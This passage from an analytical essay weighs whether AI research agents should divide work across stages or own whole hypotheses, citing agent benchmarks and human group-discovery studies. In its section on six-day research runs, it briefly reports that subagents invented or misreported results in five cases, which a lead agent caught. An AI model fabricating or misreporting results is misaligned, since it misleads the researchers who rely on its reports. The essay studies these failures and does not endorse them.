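Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about AI in *Mimosa Framework*, arguing that a single agent which adopts a wrong hypothesis early has "no mechanism to escape a flawed line of inquiry once committed". As its context grows, the agent gives less weight to the original task and more to staying consistent with its earlier output. An agent that has written "ordering does not help" in its notes may therefore interpret later results to fit that conclusion, while a second agent that has never seen the notes has no earlier conclusion to agree with.

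"No mechanism" is too strong, since a single agent can reread a log or repeat an evaluation. How often agents do so is an empirical question. Using several agents does not guarantee better revision either. Legrand and colleagues acknowledge that coordination can make agents worse at sequential reasoning, and that fixed coordination rules handle unexpected results poorly. In their own system, agents pass information only forward during a run, so an analysis agent that found signs of a faulty script could not directly return the work to the agent that wrote it. After the run, a model scores it, and the system uses the feedback to redesign the workflow.

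Agents can also work on rival hypotheses. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood were less depressed, and the other had to find no association. Both had to make defensible statistical choices, and both reached their goals. The first reported that scores on a depression questionnaire fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). The second reported a change very close to zero (p = 0.855).

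Either analysis alone would have given a misleadingly simple answer. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first one found. The competing analyses were useful, but somebody had to compare them to see what they meant.

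Fa and Culjak propose using agents as critics. Before anyone publishes a claim, an agent would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to disprove it. They argue that this kind of criticism used to take too much work to demand routinely, and that agents make it easy. They also insist that more analysis of the same data cannot replace new experiments.

However, critics also have theoretical commitments. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views. An AI critic may have no theory to defend, but it can make the same errors as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model.

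### Owners who criticise one another

Most of this evidence supports dividing research by hypothesis, which someone who favours ownership can accept, because nearly all of it concerns researchers who direct their own work. Each scientist in Zollman's model has a personal belief about the new method, chooses what to test, and interprets the results. Kitcher's chemists choose their own methods. The outsiders who entered a subfield after a leading scientist's death pursued their own ideas.

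The case is much weaker for dividing research by stage. If ten agents each perform one step of the data-ordering project, the group is still pursuing only one hypothesis. A designer could run several pipelines on different hypotheses, but each would still need someone who could connect an odd result to the hypothesis behind it.

Criticism also has to reach someone who can use it. The ten students who recovered after Wason rejected their first rule had a sheet listing every set they had tried and why. They could see which possibilities remained and were free to choose another. An agent whose only job was to write up the rule could have reworded it after being told it was wrong, but would have had little basis for finding a better one. Cognition's coding agent is in a similar position to the students when its reviewer sends it bug reports.

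Owners also have to share their numbers as well as their verdicts. If Carla had sent only "ordering still looks promising", Ben would not have known whether to move from 0.27 to 0.30 or to 0.81.

Defenders of division by stage can still reasonably answer that an analysis agent has less reason to protect a hypothesis it did not propose, and could accept a sound refutation sooner than an owner would. In the earlier calculation, the team that received only "test failed" lost 132 true hypotheses but also discarded 360 false ones. An owner who blamed every failed test on a bug would keep all 492. The owner's mistakes do more harm if tests are expensive, because the owner keeps running them on false hypotheses. The team's mistakes are harder to reverse, since nobody is likely to retest a hypothesis that everyone has dropped.

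## Does a single AI agent revise its hypotheses?

The arguments for and against division both depend on some agent in the project changing its mind when it has good reason to, which may not happen. If an agent ignores its own results, it has no revision loop for division to break, and splitting its work among ten copies of the same model would change little. On this third view, developers should train better models and worry less about how they organise them. Whether this view is right depends on how often a single agent with all the evidence revises its hypotheses.

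### Turning reasoning into graphs

The main evidence for this view comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something unknown, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra or which metal ions were in a solution. Each agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

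To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers sampled 626 traces, the written records of individual runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about evidence, or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, from evidence to the judgment it informed, and from an old hypothesis to the one that replaced it. If no arrow in the resulting graph leaves a piece of evidence, the agent apparently never used it, and if no arrow joins a hypothesis to a later version, the agent apparently never revised it.

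By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and never updated a belief in 71%. Only 26% of traces contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence. In 53%, the agent stated a hypothesis it never tested.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," it wrote. It then looked up the molecule's formula, decided that simulations can have errors, and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. The mismatch could have come from a faulty simulation rather than a wrong hypothesis, which is an instance of the Duhem problem, but the agent did not check whether it had.

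In another run, the same model requested a list of 20 candidate molecules, which included the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time without using the list. The list was in the agent's own context, so it had not been lost in a handoff.

### What the percentages measure

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is. A trace counts if the agent left even one piece of evidence unused, and a careful scientist also makes some measurements that turn out not to matter. Agents that collect more evidence have more chances to leave some unused. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models, did worst on this measure while doing best on revision:

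| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never updated a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The 71% figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The sample also included procedural tasks, which give an agent fewer hypotheses to test.

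The labelling probably made the agents look worse too. The labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and it read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages. If an agent used a result 30 messages after obtaining it, the labeller could easily miss the connection. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they were mainly judging labels the model had produced, so their review was a weak check for missing arrows. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for revision after contrary evidence. A passage in its appendix gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, far below the figures in the table.

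Even so, the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester did fail. Failures like that one certainly happened, but the percentages are a poor measure of how often they occurred.

The claim that the model matters more than the scaffold is based on a separate analysis. Ríos-García and colleagues gave each model sets of questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether an agent would succeed from these estimates, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the type and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

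These figures measure success at the tasks, not how often agents revised their hypotheses. They are also not direct evidence about dividing work, since the researchers deliberately left out multi-agent systems and both scaffolds used a single agent that kept its own history. In one scaffold, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single stream of text, while in the other it makes the requests in a structured format. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much that factor varies in the study. Three models of very different ability will account for more variance than two similar scaffolds, even if a completely different organisation would have greatly changed the results.

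A scaffold designed to support revision can have a larger effect. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of a ReAct agent on two benchmarks where agents design experiments to discover a hidden law. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, records every hypothesis in a tree and marks whether each experiment supports it, conflicts with it or is neutral. When the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole tree, and the agent can confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

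Given the same experimental budget, EpiCompass beat the other scaffolds on three benchmarks with each of three models. On a task about enzyme reactions, it raised accuracy by up to 21% relative to the best alternative. It also reduced failures to revise hypotheses. One model still did all the reasoning, so the gain came from organising its evidence better. Yu and colleagues used fairly small models, however, and a stronger model might benefit less.

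### Six days on an open question

Short tasks with a known answer give an agent little room to reconsider a whole line of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation.

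One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to warn users when the model became less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and extra money for computing. The agents could delegate to subagents, but one lead agent remained responsible for each question throughout.

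The authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also completed the engineering with almost no help, but they ran into trouble when they had to interpret their results.

The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within the first fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It had 110 hours left to run stronger tests or look for a seventh approach, but it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

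So these agents did drop hypotheses after contrary evidence, which would have counted as a good sign in the graphs, but they dropped them too easily. In the data-ordering project, this would be like abandoning the hypothesis after one failed evaluation without opening the log. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also warns that systems that judge hypotheses by scores or rules of thumb may discard valid ones too early because they don't update probabilities properly.

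Once the agents settled on a direction, they were too reluctant to leave it. They had a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper, and over fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

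The agents sometimes corrected smaller mistakes and revised particular claims, but they could not revise the plan for the whole project. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on another model seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The personality agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported results, and the lead agent caught all five.

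Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative result. A software fault also interrupted the TabPFN agent 14 times and the personality agent five times. After each interruption, the agent lost its context and resumed from its project files and a short summary. Each owner was in effect a series of agents connected by handoffs, so lost context, rather than the model's judgment, could have caused some of the failures. The researchers doubt this, because the personality agent had far fewer interruptions and failed in much the same way. When they repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new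 contribution.

### A researcher that never sees the code

Later models do much better when the goal is clear. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight machine-learning problems, in areas such as curating training data and training language models. Each model acts as a Researcher, which designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports back. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, based on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers should reflect their choice of experiments, not their programming skill.

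Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same Coder and had the same 40 hours on a single graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

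This arrangement also divides the labour, but the Researcher remains responsible for the research question, decides what each result means and chooses what to do next. It delegates only the implementation. In the data-ordering project, a Researcher could not open the faulty evaluation script, because it never sees the Coder's code. But it could read the recorded measurements as well as the report, notice that both models had an error of 3.412067, and order another evaluation. It could also question a third agent that reads the Coder's records. The Researcher therefore receives much more than a verdict of "no improvement", and it has the authority to act on the evidence.

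To find out whether the split affected the results, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a ratio of split to single agent of 1.05 with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67. The split therefore made no detectable difference, but the experiment could have missed a loss of nearly a third or a gain of two thirds. The single agent cost about half as much. The comparison gives direct evidence about only one way of dividing research, which is handing implementation to another agent. It doesn't show what happens when the agent that interprets a result has no control over the hypothesis.

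A high multiplier also does not prove that a Researcher revises its beliefs well, since it measures how quickly scores improve. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less evidence for telling a real improvement from luck. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the humans usually changed one thing at a time.

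The clear score may also have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had no score to guide them, so they had to judge for themselves whether a line of research was working.

Opus 5.0 came closer to the full revision loop when the researchers made it keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with the results that would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the confidence interval included no improvement.

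### When the test itself is wrong

*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on rule-discovery games similar to Wason's number puzzle. Models trained to reason at length generally did better than those trained only to follow instructions, but none came close to the best possible performance. The feedback in these games is always correct, so a model never has to check whether the test is at fault.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) introduces a benchmark where that question is essential. An agent receives data from heating a plate of unknown material, along with a simulator of how heat moves through a plate. It can design four more experiments before it must report three of the plate's properties, such as how well the plate conducts heat. With each property, the agent must give a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

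In some tasks the simulator leaves out something real, such as a glued joint inside the plate, so the agent has a false auxiliary assumption and a clue that could reveal it. In one example, the simulator seemed to fit the data almost perfectly but gave a conductivity 12% too low. The remaining errors were small but formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the measurement noise. Weston and colleagues also included tasks where nothing was wrong, to catch agents that distrusted every simulator.

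Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each. When the simulator left out some real physics, the ranges given by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Ríos-García and colleagues had also tested, contained the true value only 39% of the time. Turning on its extended reasoning barely improved its score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62% at its default setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94%, and Claude Fable 5.2 99%. The last two designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, for example by heating the plate gently, and did not rely on very wide ranges.

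Noticing the problem and correcting for it were partly separate skills. Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 35% of these runs, Astra in 66% and Fable 5.2 in 89%. When Opus named it, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time, while Astra's did so 82% of the time even when it had not named the missing physics. An agent can therefore protect its conclusion from a bad assumption without knowing which assumption is bad, which is often hard to establish because of the Duhem problem.

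Reasoning effort mattered as well as the choice of model. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 improved its score more than tenfold and was no longer detectably worse than Astra at default effort, but it needed at least 13 times as much reasoning. Telling the models a good strategy helped less, improving their scores but making their ranges contain the true value hardly more often.

The benchmark covers only one kind of experiment and limits an agent to 60 tool calls per task, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would abandon a failing project after three days. But it does support the claim that the model matters a great deal, because all nine models had the same tools, instructions and limits. It also undermines the conclusion that division cannot do much harm, because the best models now notice many of the clues that a bad handoff could lose.

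In the earlier calculation, bugs in the tests hid 108 true hypotheses. If agents catch bugs as often as Opus 5.5 named the missing physics, 35% of the time, an owner recovers about 38 of those hypotheses. A divided team whose handoffs lose half of the clues recovers 19. With Fable 5.2's rate of 89%, the owner recovers 96 and the team 48. Catching bugs is a different task, so the real rates could be quite different. But if handoffs keep losing the same share of clues, division loses more hypotheses as models become more observant, rising from 19 to 48 in this example. A divided team would get the full benefit of better models only if their handoffs improved too.

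## Experiments on people who share a hypothesis

Dividing research among several people usually means that more people think about the hypothesis and that each may see only part of the evidence. Experiments on small groups can separate these two changes. They suggest that adding people often helps with revision, but that splitting the evidence can leave a group worse off than one person who has all of it.

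### Two people at one screen

Okada and Simon (1995), in *Collaborative discovery in a scientific domain*, compared nine pairs of science students with nine students working alone. The students ran experiments in a computer-simulated genetics laboratory to find out how three genes control a fourth. Most of Kevin Dunbar's participants had kept a false hypothesis in the same laboratory. All nine individuals and eight of the nine pairs started with a wrong hypothesis and needed to revise it.

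The pairs' final hypotheses scored an average of 2.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.67 for the individuals'. The two groups had similar amounts of evidence, since both ran an average of 13.89 experiments and nearly all the kinds of experiment crucial for identifying the mechanism (89% for pairs, 87% for individuals).

Pairs and individuals differed in how they talked about the results. Pairs raised an alternative hypothesis in 25% of the intervals between experiments, compared with 6% for individuals. Pairs asked for a justification in 11% of intervals, which individuals almost never did. Discussing hypotheses a lot helped only students who also ran all the crucial experiments. Students who did both scored 3.75, while those who did only one, or neither, scored 2.00 or less.

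Two people also have two chances to be right, even if they never speak. To allow for this, Okada and Simon paired the individuals in every possible combination and gave each imaginary pair the better of its two scores. The average was 2.17, still below the real pairs' 2.89. But the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and the test reused the same nine people's scores many times, which probably made the result look firmer than it was. People working alone may also consider alternatives they don't mention, even when asked to think aloud.

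Larger groups did not clearly beat the best individuals. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working independently to infer general rules from examples. The groups did about as well as the second-best of the four individuals at finding the correct rule, and matched the best at rejecting implausible rules.

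A group that only matches its second-best member can still be useful, because nobody knows beforehand which of the four people will do best. When an answer is easy to check, four people can work separately and keep whichever answer passes. But answers in research are usually hard to check, so a group that reliably rejects bad hypotheses may be more useful than four people with four different answers.

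### Colleagues who question the result

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent observing four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. He followed 19 research projects, recorded the weekly meetings where scientists presented their results, and interviewed the presenters before and after.

At four meetings of one laboratory, the scientists presented 22 findings they had expected and 18 they had not. The expected findings led to 23 exchanges with colleagues, about one each, and the unexpected ones led to 176, almost ten each. The presenters also put far more effort into building theories from the unexpected findings than into explaining them away. According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar later found that more than half the experiments discussed in his recordings gave unexpected results.

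Colleagues often changed what the presenter concluded. At one meeting, a postdoctoral researcher working on HIV drew 11 general conclusions from his data. His colleagues narrowed three, widened one, replaced two and discarded one. In that laboratory, about 30% of the inferences combined a premise from one person with a premise from another.

One meeting produced a major revision. A researcher had expected one type of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but he found both types in both places. The director asked how this had happened and, when the researcher didn't know, asked what the two types had in common that could let them into the heart. After two rounds of suggestions, the group gave up its shared assumption that a single mechanism both brings the cells into an organ and starts the disease there, and proposed two separate mechanisms instead.

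The researcher still owned the project, and his colleagues had just seen the same results he had. When Dunbar asked him over the next nine months how the discovery came about, he never recalled that the others had contributed to the reasoning. If the laboratory had relied on his notes, it would probably have had no record of most of the steps.

The scientists in these laboratories did ignore unexpected findings that came early in a project and conflicted only with an auxiliary hypothesis, such as one they had adopted to get an experiment to work. The matching digits in the data-ordering project are a clue of this type, so a human laboratory might have overlooked them too.

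Dunbar had no comparison group of scientists who worked without meetings, and he chose the laboratories for their success. His recordings show that colleagues often change a scientist's interpretation, but they don't show how often the new interpretation was better.

### When each person holds a piece of the evidence

In all these studies, the people discussing a hypothesis could see the same results. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) examined what happens when group members cannot. They describe three people choosing between two options, with seven points in favour of one and four in favour of the other, all equally convincing.

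Their numbers can be applied to the data-ordering project. Suppose there are seven pieces of evidence that ordering helps and four that it doesn't. All three members know the four pieces against and one of the pieces in favour. Each also has two pieces in favour that nobody else has seen, so every member sees three pieces in favour and four against.

Suppose also that everyone starts at a probability of 0.5, and that each piece of evidence doubles or halves the odds. Each member arrives at 0.33. Someone with all eleven pieces would double the odds seven times and halve them four times, reaching 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. The three members would vote unanimously to reject the hypothesis, and averaging their probabilities would still give 0.33. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the better option until the members pool what they know.

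Discussion can fail to solve the problem because information that only one member has is less likely to come up than information everyone has. Suppose each person mentions any given piece of evidence they know with probability 0.3. The group has a 66% chance of hearing a piece that all three members know, but a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. To favour the hypothesis, a member must hear at least two of the four private pieces that the others hold, which has about a 35% chance of happening.

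Stasser and Titus tested this with 228 students, in groups of four. Each group chose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, although the group together had A's full profile. The researchers warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

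| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| A part that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| A part that favoured B for some members and C for others | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion raised support for the best candidate when everyone had the same evidence, but slightly lowered it when each person had only part of it. Initial disagreement didn't help either (bottom row). Seven of the groups with split information chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

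Later studies found the same pattern. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 of them and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, they also found that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion.

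Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing what everybody already knew, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Passing on all the information may not be enough for people to reach the best decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested people individually, not in groups. They gave each person partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The readers still hardly ever chose the best candidate. They seem to have judged the new facts by the preference they had already formed.

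Some groups do pool their clues well. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a case. When all members had the same evidence, groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had unique clues. The strangers mostly combined their opinions, while the acquaintances exchanged information.

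Splitting evidence also does little harm if each person gets a fair sample. In another of Stasser and Titus's arrangements, each member has three points for the better option and two for the other, so everyone prefers the better option before the discussion starts. A group goes wrong when the evidence everyone shares is misleading and the evidence that would correct it is divided among its members. The data-ordering project has this structure, but nobody has measured how common it is in real research.

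### Ten minutes each

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran the nearest human equivalent to a chain of AI agents with limited context. It was studying "factored cognition", the idea that people or machines can solve hard problems by breaking the thinking into small pieces that make sense on their own. Ought hoped that AI systems would eventually work on the pieces.

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from late 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each person worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then handed over the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four.

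That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. The comparison is rough because the volunteers spread their time unevenly and nobody attempted the same problems alone as a control. Ought (2018) also noted that some participants could not have solved such problems in any format, so it is hard to say how many failures were due to dividing the work.

One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

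Finding a mistake usually does require understanding the whole task. The longest relay passed through 41 people and made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the end. The line wrongly set the first digit in a record of which digits a number contained. To see the error, a player had to understand both the problem and a large program. Ten minutes was enough time to add to the work, but not to understand all of that.

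The more successful players planned for the next person. They restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for the parts they had finished, and kept a list of next steps. A test for each part could have exposed the faulty line without anyone having to understand the whole program.

Ought also tried dividing problems into trees. A participant broke a question into subquestions, and other people answered those and passed the answers back up. Reading-comprehension questions from a college entrance exam took at least one to two hours each this way, though one person could answer one in five to ten minutes. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, so it saw the time required as the main problem.

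In 2019 Ought moved from dividing the work of producing answers to dividing the work of checking them, partly because checking is often easier. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters questioned two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, who had both read a whole music review. Each of the judge's questions went to another judge, who had to choose between the experts' answers in the same way. One tree of questions grew for more than two months, through 195 assignments and 22 participants, without reaching a decision. Ought acknowledged in *What we do and why* (2019) that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

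Ought (2020) then simplified the task. Experts wrote arguments for true and false claims about 49 film reviews, and other experts added quotations that undermined them. Each judge saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false. With the most favourable settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, this method rejected 24 of 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of 24 true ones. Overall accuracy was 69% with these settings and between 55% and 59% with others.

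One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats", which could mean teenagers or immature adults. Other passages showed that they were adults, including one who had graduated from college, but the critic found it hard to fit that context into a short quotation. In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, they didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, and a judge who sees only one step has little chance of noticing such a gap.

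### What carries over to AI agents

The arithmetic of the hidden profile applies to any reasoner, however capable. If three agents each see three pieces of evidence in favour and four against, each should arrive at a probability of 0.33. A better model can request the missing evidence, but it cannot infer that evidence from the other agents' verdicts.

The reasons people fail to share information may apply less to AI agents. Stasser and Titus took back the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory. An agent can attach a file, and a designer can require every agent to list the information only it has seen before any of them gives an opinion. But telling agents to reply with a short summary could easily bring the problem back.

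Ought's time limits also exaggerate what a current agent would lose. A model can read a ten-page document in seconds and can often take in the problem and the program together. The 41-person bug is still relevant when a project outgrows an agent's context or when a designer gives each agent only its own part, because an agent can then extend the work without being able to check it.

The benefits of a laboratory meeting may be harder to reproduce. The blog post *How real science labs work* (2014) quotes Dunbar's observation that when a problem arose, laboratories whose members had similar backgrounds gained little from the group and tended to adjust the temperature or the chemical concentrations until the experiment worked. Ten copies of one model have the same training and would differ only in what they had read and done during the project, so a meeting of copies might go the same way.

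Similar people can still help one another. The students in Okada and Simon's pairs were all science undergraduates at one university, and they did better partly because each had to explain his ideas to a partner who could respond. A designer could have two copies of a model read the full results of every experiment and then question each other. The models would have to be tested to see whether the copies raise real alternatives or just agree with each other.

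## Team size, division of labour and replication in published science

Experiments on small groups last minutes or hours, and the experimenters usually know the right answer. Published science includes millions of projects, many of which took years. But nobody recorded when the people involved changed their minds, so researchers have studied the question indirectly, through citations, retractions and attempts to replicate findings.

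### Small teams and disruptive papers

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to find out how often a piece of work draws attention away from the earlier work it builds on. It used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith first introduced for patents, according to *In search of innovative potential*.

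To score a paper, a researcher counts the later papers that cite it but none of its references (n_i), those that cite both it and its references (n_j), and those that cite only its references (n_k). The score is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the data-ordering team publishes a paper, and 40 later papers cite only that paper, 10 cite it together with its references, and 50 cite only the references. Then D = (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.30, and the paper counts as disruptive, because most people who used it treated it as a new starting point. If the 40 and the 10 changed places, D would be −0.30 and the paper would count as developing existing ideas. It would have 50 citations either way.

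A well-known paper on self-organised criticality, a theory in physics, scores 0.86. A 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, scores −0.58 because later papers that cite it nearly always cite the predictions too.

Wu and colleagues found that papers, patents and software were less disruptive with each additional team member. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database of papers did not cover. The data-ordering project would be in one of these fields.

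The difference could arise because different kinds of people join large teams. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, and disruption still fell as teams grew. Their software sometimes credited papers to the wrong person, and its precision was 78% in one check, so this comparison is less exact than it sounds.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work. This could help with one kind of revision, reviving a hypothesis that everyone else has dropped, because someone has to go back to the old work first. Marshall and Warren revived the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers in this way. However, small teams funded by large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that these teams may feel bound by the plan in their grant proposal. If so, a small team can lose its flexibility without gaining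 any members.

### What the index leaves out

Wu and colleagues mostly report percentiles, which can make tiny differences look large. Review articles have an average score of −0.0009, and the original studies they review average 0.0008. This gap of 0.0017 moves a paper from about the 46th percentile to the 77th.

The score also depends on which references a paper includes. Suppose the data-ordering team adds one reference to a famous paper that 900 other papers cite. If none of the 900 cites anything else on the team's list, n_k rises from 50 to 950 and D falls from 0.30 to 0.03, although the research is the same. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so disruption and team size could seem related even if neither affects the other.

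Wu and colleagues controlled for the year of publication and found the same pattern in every period. The developers of *SciSciNet*, an open database of publications, reproduced it with 48.6 million papers. But when Alexander Petersen and colleagues reanalysed *SciSciNet* data in 2025, they found that the negative relationship was very small and turned positive in teams of eight or more.

Self-citation is another possible distortion. Larger teams cite themselves more, and a team that cites its own earlier paper will often cite the same background papers again, which raises n_j. Wu and colleagues removed all self-citations and reached the same conclusion.

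Critics have also pointed to missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, n_j and n_k are both zero, so the paper scores 1 if it has any citations. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such records explained much of an apparent decline in disruption over time. Funk and his co-authors replied that the decline remains when those records are excluded. Missing references are unlikely to explain the team-size result, because the *SciSciNet* check used only papers with at least one recorded reference.

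Even a perfect version of the index would not measure error correction. Suppose the data-ordering team publishes its false null result, and a second team finds the bug and publishes a correction. Later papers will probably cite the two together, which gives the correction a low score. If nobody finds the bug and everyone cites the false result alone, it will score as highly disruptive. The condensate paper is near the bottom of the scale although it confirmed a 70-year-old prediction. At most, the study shows that small teams start new lines of research more often, and it provides little evidence about whether they notice their mistakes sooner.

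### Who interprets the results

Teams of the same size can divide their work very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected statements from 89,575 papers about what each author had done, and grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same person did them. One group was leading work, such as conceiving and designing the study, interpreting the results and writing. The other groups were supporting work, such as collecting data, performing experiments, analysing and commenting. A team's L ratio is the share of its authors who did any leading work, so a team of ten with four leaders has a ratio of 0.4, which is about average.

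The leading group interprets the data, and the supporting group analyses it. So in a team with a low ratio of leading to supporting members, many of the people who handle the data have no part in deciding what it means. The team that lost the clue in the data-ordering project was organised this way.

Flatter teams, those with higher ratios, wrote papers that were more novel and scored as less developmental on the disruption index. These papers received fewer citations in the first ten years and more after twenty. The differences remained when Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same researchers and controlled for team size, field, funding and authors' career length.

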